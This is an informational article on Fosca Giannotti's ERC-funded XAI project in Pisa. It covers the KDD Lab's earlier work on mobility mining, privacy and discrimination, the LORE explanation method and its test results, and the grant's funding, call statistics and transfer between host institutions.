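# Fosca Giannotti's ERC project on explaining AI decisions: origins, funding, team and organization

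## The Pisa laboratory and its work on data mining, privacy and discrimination

"XAI: Science and technology for the explanation of AI decision making" was a research project that the computer scientist Fosca Giannotti led in Pisa, Italy, from October 2019 to September 2025. The European Research Council (ERC), which funds research that scientists themselves propose, gave it a €2.5 million grant (no. 834756). The researchers looked for ways to explain the decisions of machine-learning systems whose inner logic is hidden.

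### Black boxes, explanations and grants

Suppose a bank trains a machine-learning model on the records of its past borrowers. For each new applicant, the model takes features such as income, age and savings and returns a class (good or bad credit) or a score, without giving reasons. Such a system is a black box, a decision system whose inner logic is hidden from its users or too complex for them to follow. When Giannotti's laboratory, the Knowledge Discovery and Data Mining Laboratory (KDD Lab), announced the grant in *ERC Advanced Grant to Fosca Giannotti*, it also warned that training data may contain human prejudices and accidents of collection, and that a model that learns from them may make unfair or wrong decisions.

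Explainable AI, or XAI, is research on making the decisions of AI systems understandable to people. XAI is also the short name of Giannotti's project. One approach is to produce a post-hoc explanation of a black-box model, which is made after training and leaves the model unchanged. The other is to build a model that is transparent by design, such as a short list of if-then rules, so that a person can read its logic as the explanation. *Trustworthy AI at KDD Lab* (Giannotti, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023), an overview of the group's work, sets both as goals and warns of a trade-off between how well a model performs and how easily people can interpret it.

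Explanations can also be local, covering one decision, or global, covering the model's behaviour as a whole. A rejected applicant usually wants something more practical. A counterfactual explanation provides this by stating what would have to change in the case for the decision to be different. Giannotti gave the example of a mortgage in an interview with the Fondazione Giannino Bassetti, an Italian foundation concerned with responsible innovation. She said an applicant should learn why the answer was yes or, if it was no, what to do to meet the requirements.

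An ERC Advanced Grant funds one established researcher, the principal investigator (PI), to lead a project of their own design, usually for five years. The host institution employs the PI and holds the grant. A beneficiary is any institution that receives part of the money under the grant agreement.

### A laboratory with two parents

Data mining is the automatic search for patterns in large collections of data. The Fondazione Giannino Bassetti dates the founding of Pisa's KDD Lab to 1994 and counts it among the first research centres in the field. The laboratory's own profile, *Giannotti Fosca*, gives the same year. Giannotti has co-led the laboratory "since 1996", according to the *Fosca Giannotti* page of the Scuola Normale Superiore (SNS), the small, selective university in Pisa where she became a full professor during the project. The two dates are consistent if the shared leadership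 began two years after the laboratory was founded.

The other leader was Dino Pedreschi, a computer scientist at the University of Pisa. In July 1999 he announced the group's website in a data-mining newsletter. *new web site* (Pedreschi, 1999) described a joint research group of the university's Computer Science Department and CNUCE, an institute of Italy's National Research Council (CNR). CNUCE later became ISTI-CNR, the council's institute of information science and technologies in Pisa.

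Members of the shared laboratory have different employers. The title page of a privacy paper that Giannotti and Pedreschi wrote with two colleagues in the 2000s lists all four under the "Pisa KDD Laboratory", but it gives Giannotti's address as ISTI-CNR, on the council's research campus, and Pedreschi's as the university department across town. The staff list on ISTI-CNR's *Knowledge Discovery and Data Mining (KDD)* page still separates people by employer. The institute's own employees, including the present head, Mirco Nanni, are listed as researchers and technologists. Giannotti, now at SNS, is listed as a research associate, as are Riccardo Guidotti and Salvatore Ruggieri of the university. The host of an ERC grant must employ the PI, so the host is one of the parent institutions and never the laboratory itself.

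Giannotti had come to data mining from databases and logic. She graduated in computer science from the University of Pisa in 1982 and stayed for two years as a research fellow. According to the University of Pisa's *Fosca Giannotti* page, she then worked at an industrial research laboratory in Pisa from 1987, spent 1989–1990 at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation in Austin, Texas, and joined CNR in 1990. She worked at CNUCE until 2001 and then at ISTI-CNR, where she became director of research in 2007. She also spent time at the CWI research centre in Amsterdam in 1993 and at the University of California, Los Angeles. Pedreschi followed a similar path. According to an older version of the laboratory's profile *Pedreschi Dino*, he was in Austin in 1989–1990, in Amsterdam in 1993 and in Los Angeles in 1995, working on logic programming and deductive databases, which store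 general rules alongside facts and derive new facts from them.

The 1999 agenda reflects that background. Pedreschi wanted to turn extracted knowledge into readable "higher-level rules" that end users could easily apply, and to build the tools on a logic-based database language.

### Patterns in movement

The laboratory's best-known early subject was how people move. The European Commission funded GeoPKDD (*Geographic Privacy-aware Knowledge Discovery and Delivery*), which ran from 1 December 2005 to 31 March 2009. Mobile phones and satellite navigation had begun to record the movements of almost everyone. The project's researchers wanted to use these records for purposes such as traffic planning and public transport without exposing the people recorded. According to the project description on CORDIS, the European Union's public record of the research it funds, new services would also be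 more widely accepted if people could trust the technology with their data.

The central technical idea is the trajectory pattern, which Giannotti, Nanni and colleagues (2007) presented in *Trajectory pattern mining* at KDD, a data-mining conference. A trajectory is a list of positions, each with a time. A trajectory pattern is a sequence of places with the typical travel time from each place to the next. In *T-patterns*, a technical report on the same work, Giannotti, Nanni and Pedreschi give the example of a pattern that leads from a railway station to a castle square in 15 minutes, and from there to a museum in 2 hours and 15 minutes. They interpret it as the behaviour of tourists, who hurry to the main attraction and linger there.

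To find such patterns, a program counts the trajectories that contain them. No two people walk in exactly the same way, so the count needs tolerances. A trajectory contains a pattern if it passes close enough to each place in the right order and each travel time differs from the pattern's by no more than a threshold τ. If τ is ten minutes, a visitor who took 20 minutes to reach the castle square and 2 hours 10 minutes from there to the museum counts towards the pattern above, but one who reached the museum half an hour after the castle does not. A pattern is frequent if the number of trajectories that contain it reaches a minimum the analyst has chosen. The pattern does not specify which streets people took or what time they set out.

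The places need not be known beforehand. Giannotti and Trasarti, in *Mobility, Data Mining and Privacy*, explain the basic procedure in four steps:

1. Lay a grid over the map and count the trajectories that cross each cell.
2. Merge neighbouring busy cells into larger regions of interest.
3. Rewrite every trajectory as a sequence of these regions with times.
4. Search the rewritten sequences for those that recur with similar travel times.

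Giannotti and Trasarti also describe a way to predict movement from the results. A method called WhereNext merges many trajectory patterns, each describing one habit of some of the population, into a single tree that models movement in the whole area. Patterns with the same beginning share a branch. The program predicts where a moving person will go next by finding the path in the tree that best matches the journey so far and looking at what follows.

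### What published patterns give away

*Anonymity preserving pattern discovery* (Atzori, Bonchi, Giannotti and Pedreschi, 2008) argues, against the common belief, that patterns found by data mining can reveal information about individuals even when each pattern holds for hundreds of people. The four had published a first version, *k-Anonymous Patterns*, in 2005. Their main example is a hospital whose doctors may analyse their patients' records freely but also want to share the rules they discover with other researchers, who have no right to know anything about a particular patient.

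Subtracting one published count from another can expose individuals. If 80 patients in the records have characteristic A and 78 have both A and B, each group is large, but the two numbers together reveal that exactly two patients have A without B. Someone who already knows one of the two may then learn more about that patient. Atzori and colleagues show that even a single rule can reveal both numbers. Their example holds for 80 people with a confidence of 98.7%, where confidence is the share of the people matching the "if" part who also match the "then" part. Dividing 80 by 0.987 gives about 81, so the publisher of the rule has unintentionally singled out one person as the exception. More accurate rules increase this risk because they have fewer exceptions.

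Another of their examples shows how this hurts somebody. One published rule states that 99.9% of people aged 27 in a certain postcode were born in the United States, and the counts imply that exactly one was not. A second rule covers only the Christians in that group, and its counts also leave one person born abroad, who must be the same person. A neighbour who knows a foreign-born 27-year-old in that postcode now knows that the person is Christian, although neither rule looks dangerous or mentions anyone born abroad.

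Atzori and colleagues adapted k-anonymity, an existing standard for publishing data. It requires every combination of attributes that outsiders could look up elsewhere (sex, date of birth, postcode) to fit at least k records, so that each person is hidden among at least k. They applied this condition to patterns instead of data. A set of patterns is k-anonymous if each pattern in it holds for at least k people, and if the same is true of every further pattern that someone could infer from the set. With k at 10, the counts of 80 and 78 each pass the test alone but fail it together. They then gave algorithms that find all such leaks and close them by slightly distorting the published patterns, without changing the data. They noted that the same reasoning applies to classification rules and to the branches of a decision tree (a model that sorts cases by a series of questions), which are also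 forms one might want to use to explain a decision.

Trajectories are harder to protect, because a person's movements are almost unique. Replacing names with pseudonyms does little when the trail starts every morning at the same house and ends at the same office. *Movement Data Anonymity through Generalization* (Monreale, Andrienko and colleagues, 2010), whose co-authors included Giannotti and Pedreschi, makes positions coarser. The method divides the territory into areas fitted to the data, replaces each point with the centre of its area, and then transforms the result until every journey is indistinguishable from at least k − 1 others. Earlier, Pensa, Monreale and colleagues (2008) hid the rare stretches of a sequence, which are likely to identify a person, and kept the frequent ones that analysts want.

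"Privacy by design" is one of the 2008 paper's keywords. It means building privacy protection into the analysis from the start, with a particular use of the data in mind, so that the results remain useful. Any such method discards information, so the question is always how much of the rest the analyst can use. Giannotti and Trasarti report good results for both privacy and usefulness in tests on real satellite-navigation data, which is encouraging, though this is the developers' own evaluation.

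### Discrimination in decision records

The third line of work, on discrimination, came from the university side of the laboratory, and Giannotti was not among its authors. *Discrimination aware data mining* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2008) asked how to tell from a classification rule whether it treats a protected group unfairly. *Data mining for discrimination discovery* (Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini, 2010) extended the answer into a method for searching whole archives of past decisions. The method works the same way whether a loan officer or a computer program made the decisions.

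Their measure is the extended lift. Let B be a context, for instance residence in a certain district, let A be membership of a protected group, and let C be an outcome such as the refusal of a loan. Write conf(B→C) for the share of people in context B who get outcome C. Then:

extended lift = conf(A,B→C) / conf(B→C)

If the bank refuses 25% of all applicants from the district and 75% of the applicants from a minority within it, the extended lift is 75 / 25 = 3. The bank refuses minority applicants three times as often as applicants from the district overall. The analyst sets a threshold α and classes every rule with an extended lift of at least α as discriminatory. The choice of α is a legal and political matter.

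When there are two possible outcomes, the measure can be low for one and high for the other. Ruggieri and colleagues showed this with the public German credit dataset, which covers 1,000 bank customers with good or bad credit ratings. Among customers who wanted a loan for a used car and had no checking account, 96.3% had a good rating, compared with 84.6% of the women in that group who were not single. The lift for a good rating is 0.88, which looks harmless. But 15.4% of these women had a bad rating, compared with 3.7% of the whole group, a lift of 4.15. They therefore added a stricter test that checks both outcomes.

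Pedreschi and colleagues showed that deleting race and sex from a bank's records is not enough to prevent discrimination when other knowledge is available. Their example is redlining, the practice of refusing credit to whole neighbourhoods. In the later paper's worked example, the dataset has no entries on race, but 95% of the people in one New York neighbourhood have a bad credit rating, and 80% of its residents are black according to the census. Even if all 20 non-black residents in every 100 have bad ratings, at least 75 of the 80 black residents must have them too, or about 94%. The citywide rate is 25%, so the analyst can work out that the lift is at least 3.7 without knowing any individual's race. Ruggieri and colleagues note the similarity to privacy research, where outside knowledge undoes the anonymity of a dataset.

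The search produces many rules, and some of the most striking rest on very few people. In the German data, older women who were not single and wanted a used car had a bad rating in every case, a lift of 6.06, but the rule covers only three customers, or 0.3% of the records. Another rule, with a lift of 9, comes from two bad ratings among 18 people with large savings. Rules like these show an auditor where to look, but little more. *Measuring Discrimination in Socially-Sensitive Decision Records* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2009) added tests of statistical significance. It also applied the method to classifiers that had learned from biased decisions, and corrected the offending rules. Even a significant difference could be due to a legitimate factor that the records don't include.

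### SoBigData

By the time of the ERC award, Giannotti was running SoBigData, a European research infrastructure for studying society through the digital traces people leave. It was a shared online platform of datasets, methods and computing services. According to Giannotti, Trasarti and colleagues in *SoBigData*, it ran from September 2015 to August 2019 with a budget of 6 million under the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme. CNR coordinated it, and the partners included the University of Pisa, SNS, and universities and institutes in Sheffield, London, Tartu, Helsinki, Hannover, Zurich and Delft.

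In January 2018 the platform held more than 120 datasets and methods and had nearly a thousand users. Researchers used it to study themes such as cities, migration, public debate and sport. The partners set up an ethical and legal board, and Jeroen van den Hoven, a professor of moral philosophy, was one of the principal investigators. Giannotti came to the XAI project after four years of coordinating a dozen institutions on research with personal data. A successor, SoBigData++, ran alongside the XAI project until the end of 2024.

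### From patterns to explanations

The group connects this earlier work to its research on explanation. In the 2023 overview, written when the XAI project was well under way, Giannotti and colleagues call themselves "precursors in the ethical management of personal data" and list privacy, fairness and explainability together as fields in which they were early. Giannotti gave a different account when the Fondazione Giannino Bassetti asked her about explainable AI. She dated the field to about 2016, pointed to an American defence research programme and European data-protection law, and did not mention the laboratory's older papers.

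The papers support part of the claim. The clearest link is their use of rules. One explanation method in the 2023 overview learns a logical rule that accounts for a single decision of a black box, along with counterfactual rules that would have led to another outcome. Another method merges many such local explanations into a global one, much as WhereNext had merged trajectory patterns into a tree. That comparison appears in neither the overview nor the earlier papers, and it should not be given too much weight, since if-then rules were common in data mining long before anyone in Pisa used them to explain a black box. The founders' training in logic is more particular to this group.

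The other thread is auditing. Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini examined cases and outcomes without needing to know how the outcomes were produced, and they warned that prejudices learned from old data can lie "deeply hidden within a classifier". Post-hoc explanation also starts from outside the system, but researchers can give the black box new cases and observe its outputs, which is a large advantage over working from an archive of old decisions. One of the group's explainers for text does this by swapping words in a document and checking whether the classification changes. The discrimination papers of 2008 to 2010 contain no comparable method.

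The argument for the work changed least. Atzori and colleagues wrote that data mining would meet "insuperable obstacles" if people could not fully trust it, and proposed anonymity as the solution. In the Fondazione Giannino Bassetti interview, Giannotti gave lack of trust as one reason why few companies were adopting AI, and proposed explanation as the solution. These remedies can conflict, because a rule that explains a decision also reveals something about the people in the training data. The group has continued to work on this problem. The computer science bibliography dblp lists, on its *Fosca Giannotti* page, a 2025 article in which Francesca Naretto, Anna Monreale and Giannotti measure how much explanations compromise privacy.

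## From the 2018 papers on black boxes to the ERC award

In the first half of 2018 the Pisa group produced three papers on explaining black boxes, all co-written by Riccardo Guidotti, Anna Monreale, Salvatore Ruggieri, Franco Turini, Dino Pedreschi and Fosca Giannotti. In February they surveyed the existing methods, in May they proposed their own, LORE, and in June they set out a research programme with Luca Pappalardo of ISTI-CNR. Giannotti applied for an ERC Advanced Grant in that year's round, which closed on 30 August.

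The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which came into force on 25 May 2018, made the subject urgent. It entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. In *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) noted that legal scholars disagreed about the scope of this right, but argued that it would remain a "dead letter" in any case until someone developed technology to extract the explanations.

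### The survey

The literature was scattered, and different research communities meant different things by "explanation". Guidotti and colleagues sorted it by the problem each method tries to solve, and found four:

- **Model explanation:** find a readable model that imitates the black box as a whole.
- **Outcome explanation:** account for one decision of the black box.
- **Inspection:** show how the black box behaves, for example by plotting how its output changes as one input varies.
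- **Transparent box design:** train a readable model on the data in the first place, so that there is no black box to explain.

They grouped the methods for each problem by the form of the explanation (a decision tree, a set of rules, a list of weights), the type of black box and the type of data.

The survey also separates accuracy from fidelity. Accuracy measures how often a model is right, while fidelity measures how often an imitation agrees with the black box. If a bank's model wrongly rejects ten good borrowers, a faithful imitation rejects the same ten. Fidelity matters more for an explanation, because the applicant wants to know why this model refused the loan, even if its reasons were bad.

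Guidotti and colleagues found that researchers usually judged how understandable an explanation was by its size, such as the depth of a decision tree or the number of rules. None of the works they reviewed had measured how long people took to understand an explanation.

### How LORE explains one decision

*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) addressed outcome explanation. Its method, LORE (LOcal Rule-based Explanations), works on data in tables. The user doesn't need to know how the black box works internally, but must be able to submit as many cases to it as necessary. Guidotti and colleagues expected this to be possible in a court case, or when a company tests its own product.

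LORE relies on the idea that the boundary between "grant" and "deny" may be very complicated overall and still be simple in the neighbourhood of any one applicant. The procedure is as follows:

1. Take one case and the black box's decision on it.
2. Generate about a thousand similar artificial cases, half with the same decision and half with the opposite one.
3. Fit a small decision tree to these cases, using the black box's decisions as labels.
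4. Follow the original case down the tree. The conditions along its path form the rule that explains the decision.
5. Look at the paths that lead to the opposite decision and keep those that would require the fewest changes. These are the counterfactuals.

A genetic algorithm, a search procedure modelled on evolution, carries out the second step. It starts with identical copies of the original case, swaps values between pairs of cases, replaces some values at random, and keeps the fittest results for the next round. After ten rounds it stops. For an artificial case z near the original case x, the fitness is:

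fitness(z) = I(b(z) = b(x)) + (1 − d(x, z)) − I(z = x)

Here b is the black box, d is a distance between 0 and 1, and I is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. A case at distance 0.1 with the same decision scores 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. A case at the same distance with the opposite decision scores 0.9, and an exact copy of x scores 1. The algorithm then runs again with the first condition reversed, to find close cases with the opposite decision. Together, the two runs produce many cases near the decision boundary, where they are most useful for building the tree.

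The paper's own example is a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 whose loan application the black box has denied. In the fitted tree, the clerk's path gives the rule "age at most 25, job clerk, income at most 900: deny". Four other paths lead to a loan:

| Path to a loan | Conditions the clerk fails |
|---|---|
| Age at most 25, clerk, income over 900 | 1 (income) |
| Age over 17 and at most 25, other job | 1 (job) |
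| Age over 25, other job, income at most 1,500 | 2 (age, job) |
| Age over 25, income over 1,500 | 2 (age, income) |

LORE keeps the first two and turns each into a concrete case with the smallest possible change, such as the same clerk with an income just above 900.

The first counterfactual is useful advice. The second would require the clerk to find a different job at the same pay, because LORE counts the conditions that must change but doesn't account for how hard they are to change. Guidotti and colleagues acknowledged this problem in a footnote, noting that nobody can lower their age or change their race. Another of their examples comes from the records behind COMPAS, a commercial score of the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The rule for one high-risk classification includes "African-American", and one of the counterfactuals is "Native American". This is worthless as advice to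 the defendant, but an auditor looking for the kind of discrimination the group had studied since 2008 would want to see it.

### Test results

Giannotti and her colleagues tested LORE on the German credit data, the records of more than 10,000 defendants scored by COMPAS, and census data on the incomes of 48,842 people. For each dataset they trained three kinds of black box: a random forest (many decision trees that vote), a neural network and a support vector machine. On average across the datasets and black boxes, LORE's tree gave the same decision as the black box on the case in question 96% of the time. The trees were also small, averaging fewer than five levels deep on the COMPAS data, compared with 12 for a single tree that imitated the whole black box.

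The main competitor was LIME, a method from 2016 that generates neighbours at random and gives each feature a weight. LORE agreed with the black box more often in six of the nine combinations of dataset and model, and LIME in the other three. LORE's widest lead was on the COMPAS data with a random forest, 94% against 83%. LIME did better on the census data with a neural network, almost 100% against 92%. LORE was also compared with Anchor, a successor of LIME that also produces rules. When the same case was explained ten times, LORE's rules overlapped more from run to run than Anchor's in every combination. They were still not identical, so two people with the same data could receive somewhat different explanations.

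The counterfactuals were much less reliable than the rules. When the researchers submitted the changed cases to the black box, it reversed its decision as the tree had predicted only 59% of the time, so a person who followed the advice exactly would have received the same answer as before in about two cases out of five. The genetic algorithm still helped, because simpler ways of generating neighbours achieved only 35% to 50%. The researchers also called LORE's explanations easier to understand than LIME's, but they based this on comparing examples and left experiments with people for later.

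### From local rules to a global explanation

LORE explains one decision at a time. In *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems*, Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues (2018) proposed combining such local explanations into an explanation of the whole model. They assumed that logical rules are the best language for explanations, that the decision boundary is usually simple near any one case, and that similar cases have similar explanations. They defended the second assumption by arguing that a model with a complex boundary around every case has probably memorised its training data and learned nothing general. This is reasonable, but a good model could still have a complex boundary around some cases.

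The method first produces a local explanation for every available case. It then merges the two most similar explanations into a more general one, and repeats this until only one is left. The mergers form a tree, with hundreds of specific rules at the bottom and one very general rule at the top. Finally, the method cuts the tree at the level that best balances fidelity against the number of rules. In a first test on the COMPAS data, with a random forest as the black box, this reduced about 600 rules to about 50 with comparable fidelity. Pedreschi and colleagues called the result promising and said it needed far more testing.

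They also wanted richer rules. Suppose one rule refuses credit when the credit balance is at most 200 and the checking balance at most 300, and another does so with limits of 300 and 200. Both are instances of a single rule with limits a and 500 − a, where a is between 200 and 300. The merged rule is shorter, and it suggests that the black box may be using a quantity that isn't in the data, something like the sum of the two balances.

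### The funded objective

The project's official objective, in CORDIS's *Justifying AI decision making*, opens with a story about a wealthy friend of Giannotti's who asks his bank for a credit card for a holiday and gets a very low limit. The teller cannot explain it, so the friend takes his question up to the bank's executives and learns that an algorithm has lowered his credit score. A long investigation shows that it did so because the former owner of his house had bad credit.

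Most of what follows the story was already in the June paper:

| Part of the funded objective | In the June 2018 paper |
|---|---|
| Local-to-global framework: a language of rules, local explanations, and their generalisation into global ones | Yes, as the core of the programme |
| Causal explanations | Yes, briefly, as a "novel avenue of research" |
| Mechanistic or physical models of the process that generated the data | No |
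| Infrastructure for benchmarking and for users to assess explanations | No |
| Collecting decision records from the public | Yes, through "watchdog platforms" |
| Ethical and legal framework | Only as motivation, with the GDPR as the main example |
| Case studies in health and fraud detection | No, though medicine appears among the fields that need explanations |

Several of the additions also appear in *Meaningful Explanations of Black Box AI Decision Systems*, by the original six authors, including Pedreschi and Giannotti. The paper includes the benchmarking, the legal framework and the two fields for case studies, and its abstract matches the CORDIS text almost word for word in places. It appeared in July 2019 as a "Blue Sky" paper at AAAI, a large AI conference, so much of the plan was public before the project began.

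The 2019 paper also gives the reason for the work on causes. A machine-learning model relies on statistical associations that hold only while new cases resemble the old ones. A causal model could show what would happen if conditions changed.

The credit card story is a harder case than anything LORE had handled. LORE varies the features in a table and observes the effect, but the friend could not have known that his house's history was one of those features. In the June paper, Pedreschi and colleagues called such hidden features "very challenging" and suggested supplementing the explanations with outside information, such as official neighbourhood statistics. That might expose a rule about a whole district, but it would not easily reveal one previous owner's debt.

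### Rudin's objection

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, rejected this whole approach for high-stakes decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that explaining black boxes "is likely to perpetuate bad practices" and could do catastrophic harm to society. She wants developers to build interpretable models from the start, and gives examples from criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision. She posted the paper in November 2018, after the ERC call had closed, so Giannotti's proposal cannot have been a reply to it. But the group did know her earlier work, since the LORE paper cites a method she and a colleague had designed for learning readable lists of rules.

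The disagreement is largely about whether readable models are less accurate. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* describes accuracy as something researchers sometimes sacrifice for interpretability. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) argues that when the stakes are high, developers should always aim for an interpretable model as accurate as the black box, that it is unclear whether a black box is ever necessary in such cases, and that most people never try to do without one. If that is right, an explained black box has no advantage over a readable model, and the explanation adds errors of its own. In LORE's results, the tree disagreed with the black box in about 4% of cases on the decision it was supposed to explain, and the counterfactuals failed far more often.

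The XAI project had a partial answer to Rudin. CORDIS lists "how to design transparency in ML models" among its research topics, and to the extent that the researchers built models that are transparent by design, they were doing what Rudin asked. But by "explanation by design", which is also the subject of the planned case studies, Pedreschi and colleagues meant that data scientists should be free to use "non-interpretable models such as complex deep learning" but should develop an explanation alongside them. By Rudin's distinction, this is still explaining a black box.

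The better defence is that some people have no say in the choice of model. COMPAS is a trade secret, and a defendant or an auditor cannot replace it with a readable model. Rudin's advice helps only those who build or buy such systems. For everyone else, testing the black box from outside may be the only option. But LORE depends on unlimited access, which the owner of a secret model has little reason to grant unless a court orders it.

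### The 2018 call

Giannotti applied to the European Research Council's 2018 call for Advanced Grants (ERC-2018-ADG). The council's *Applications for ERC Advanced Grants 2018* (2018) counted 2,052 applications, 905 of them in physical sciences and engineering, the domain that includes computer science. According to its *Advanced Grant Call 2018* (2019), the panels evaluated 2,027 proposals, passed 519 to the second of two steps and funded 222. In Giannotti's domain, they evaluated 891, passed 228 to the second step and funded 99. The council listed interviews with Advanced Grant applicants as new for its 2020 calls, so the 2018 panels presumably decided on the written proposals alone.

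The council announced the results on 28 March 2019. Times Higher Education reported a success rate of 10.8% (222 of 2,052 applications). The council's own figure is 10.9% because it leaves out applications it did not evaluate.

Giannotti's grant was one of 12 awarded by PE6, the computer science panel. The European Research Council's *ERC Advanced Grants 2018 List of Principal Investigators* (2019) lists CNR as her host "at time of application". The KDD Lab pointed out that three other winners, Marlon Dumas, Aris Gionis and Dirk Helbing, belonged to her SoBigData consortium. Dumas and Gionis also won in PE6, so members of the consortium received a quarter of that panel's grants.

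The council dates the grant to 2018, the year of the call, while the laboratory announced it as a grant "for year 2019", the year of the award. The KDD Lab's *Science and technology for the eXplanation of AI decision making* gives the project's original dates as 30 September 2019 to 30 September 2024.

On the day of the announcement, La Repubblica published an article on the two Italian winners in AI, Giannotti and Giuseppe De Giacomo of Sapienza University in Rome. *Intelligenza artificiale, due italiani tra i ricercatori premiati dall'European Research Council* (D'Alessandro, 2019) reports that Giannotti credited the award to the work at the KDD Lab, which she coordinated with Pedreschi. She also noted that only four of the computing grants had gone to women and that three of the four were Italian, two of them working abroad, and called this something to be proud of. The official list confirms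 that four of the 12 grants went to women, namely Giannotti, Catuscia Palamidessi, Marta Kwiatkowska and Cecilia Mascolo. That is a third, compared with 43 out of 222, or 19%, in the call as a whole.

She was less happy with the support for applicants in Italy. She said institutions abroad made winning ERC grants a goal and gave their researchers more help, and that Italy had to start doing the same. The results are consistent with her complaint but don't prove it. D'Alessandro counts 23 Italian winners, which put Italy fourth by nationality, but ten of them worked in other countries. Italy ranked sixth by the number of projects it hosted, with 14.

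## The budget, the three institutions and the change of host

The European Union covered the whole €2.5 million cost of the XAI project and at first assigned about half of it to CNR, Giannotti's employer. Fabio Disconzi's web page *XAI*, which reproduces early CORDIS data, gives the division at the start:

| Institution | Role | EU contribution | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNR | Host | €1,265,750 | 50.6% |
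| University of Pisa | Beneficiary | €1,022,000 | 40.9% |
| SNS | Beneficiary | €212,250 | 8.5% |

### How one person's grant pays three institutions

The host of an ERC grant takes on duties towards the PI, including providing insurance, leave and safe working conditions. The European Research Council sets out these duties in a supplementary agreement. When team members work for other institutions, those institutions can join the grant agreement as beneficiaries.

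This arrangement suited the KDD Lab. Most of Giannotti's co-authors on the 2018 papers belonged to the University of Pisa, which helps explain why the university received about 80% as much funding as CNR.

The University of Pisa lists 12 ERC grants, ten as host institution and two, XAI and a project on cell biology, as a beneficiary. It lists Dino Pedreschi as the "PI" for XAI, which is slightly misleading because Giannotti was the grant's only principal investigator. Pedreschi was the investigator for the university's part.

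The Scuola Normale Superiore (SNS) had a €212,250 share of the grant two years before Giannotti worked there. The money probably went at least partly on doctoral training, since the KDD Lab invited applications under the grant jointly with the SNS doctoral programme in data science. In its later *Announcement of public selection for 1 research grant*, with a deadline of 27 December 2022, SNS offered a one-year contract on the XAI project at €33,000 gross. At that rate, its share would have paid one junior researcher for a little over six years, with nothing left for travel, equipment or overheads.

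### A chair at the Scuola Normale

Giannotti changed employers two years into the project. In the summer of 2021 she was still using a CNR address in a call for doctoral students. On 2 August, Corriere della Sera published an interview with her, *Io, prima informatica con cattedra alla Normale* (Permisi, 2021), which reported that in November she would take up SNS's first chair of computer science.

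Giannotti explained that the school's science faculty had traditionally had chairs only in the "pure sciences". Its view had changed about two years earlier, when the selection procedure for the new chair began. The only reason she gave was that the school had come to see computer science as an important science. She did not connect the selection procedure to the ERC award, although both date from the same year and a professor who may bring a large grant is attractive to any university.

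She also told Permisi that the move was not a break with her earlier work and that she would stay within Pisa's research community. By February 2022 she was running a course on explainable AI at the school. She signed a notice about guest seminars, *Avviso Seminari nell'ambito del corso Explainable AI* (Giannotti, 2022), as PI of the XAI grant and listed both SNS and the KDD Lab at ISTI-CNR as her affiliations.

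### The rule that lets a grant move

A PI who changes jobs can take an ERC grant along, which the ERC calls portability. Under the supplementary agreement, the host must let the grant agreement be transferred to a new beneficiary if the PI asks. It must also hand over any advance payment not yet covered by an approved financial report. For example, a host that has received €500,000 in advance and has an approved report for €350,000 of spending must hand over the remaining €150,000.

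The European Research Council Executive Agency, which manages the grants, explained how transfers work in a presentation on the rights and obligations of principal investigators (PIs). A PI can ask to move a grant to a new host at any time and for any reason that benefits the PI, as long as the project can still achieve its objectives. The old host can object only if national law forbids the transfer. The new host has to agree to join, and the agency approves the change after checking its legal, financial, scientific and ethical aspects.

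The two hosts and the PI negotiate what happens to the research team, the equipment, the remaining funds and the intellectual property. These negotiations can be awkward, because the old host may lose staff and money to a competitor and has little power to refuse. Hosts know about this risk beforehand, because they promise to allow a transfer in the commitment letter they give the European Research Council when supporting an application. The letters for the 2020 and 2027 calls both include this promise.

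The transfer in Pisa avoided most of the usual difficulties. SNS was already a beneficiary, so it did not need to join the agreement. The members of the KDD Lab could keep their jobs and offices, and Giannotti remained associated with ISTI-CNR. This presumably left the money as the main thing to negotiate.

### When the grant moved, and how much went with it

The early data give CNR's address in Rome for the host institution, but the current CORDIS entry places the host in Pisa. The new host is probably SNS, since the University of Pisa describes itself as a beneficiary and Giannotti worked at SNS by then.

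The grant probably moved to SNS at the same time as Giannotti, who was due to start there in November 2021, although this is inferred from the reporting calendar and not documented. Hosts of ERC grants from this period normally reported their spending every 18 months, so a project that ran without interruption from 1 October 2019 to 30 September 2025 would have had four reporting periods, the last starting on 1 April 2024. But CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 5* covers a fifth period, which began on 1 November 2024. A restart of the calendar on 1 November 2021 would explain both the extra period and its start date, because two 18-month periods from that day end on 31 October 2024.

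Neither the university's list nor *XAI*, CNR's own project record, gives the revised shares, so it is unclear how much CNR gave up. There are signs that SNS received more than its original 8.5%. Besides the contract of December 2022, the school had two fixed-term research posts open until 17 February 2023, which Giannotti (2023) advertised under the XAI project's name in *The social dimensions of human-centered AI*, a talk in Buenos Aires. Three posts in quick succession would have strained a budget of €212,250, part of which the school must already have spent.

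The school's accounts are consistent with this but don't prove it. Scuola Normale Superiore's *Relazione integrata 2024* (2026) puts its research income from the EU and international public bodies at €1.22 million in 2021, slightly less than CNR's original share of this grant. That income almost doubled to €2.42 million in 2022, the first full year after Giannotti's arrival, but the school had 22 EU projects under way that year, and the total combines their income.

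CNR seems to have kept a part in the project. Its record, last updated in October 2024, still lists ISTI-CNR as the responsible institute and Giannotti as project manager, with a CNR telephone number and e-mail address. She had left for SNS nearly three years earlier, so the record is weak evidence of who held the grant. ISTI-CNR's *XAI* is better evidence of CNR's continued part. It gives the duration as 72 months, but the original plan was for 60, so the institute must have revised the entry after the extension and presumably still counted the project as its own.

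### An extra year

The project ended on 30 September 2025, a year later than planned. Neither CORDIS's final report nor ISTI-CNR's record gives a reason. Possible causes include the Covid-19 pandemic, which began a few months after the project started, and the change of host, which may have interrupted hiring. The extension may well have been "no-cost", meaning more time without more money. Requests for such extensions are common enough that UKRO's *ERC Post-Award Factsheet* (2023), a guide for British research institutions, includes them among its nine standard questions.

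### Other money in the laboratory

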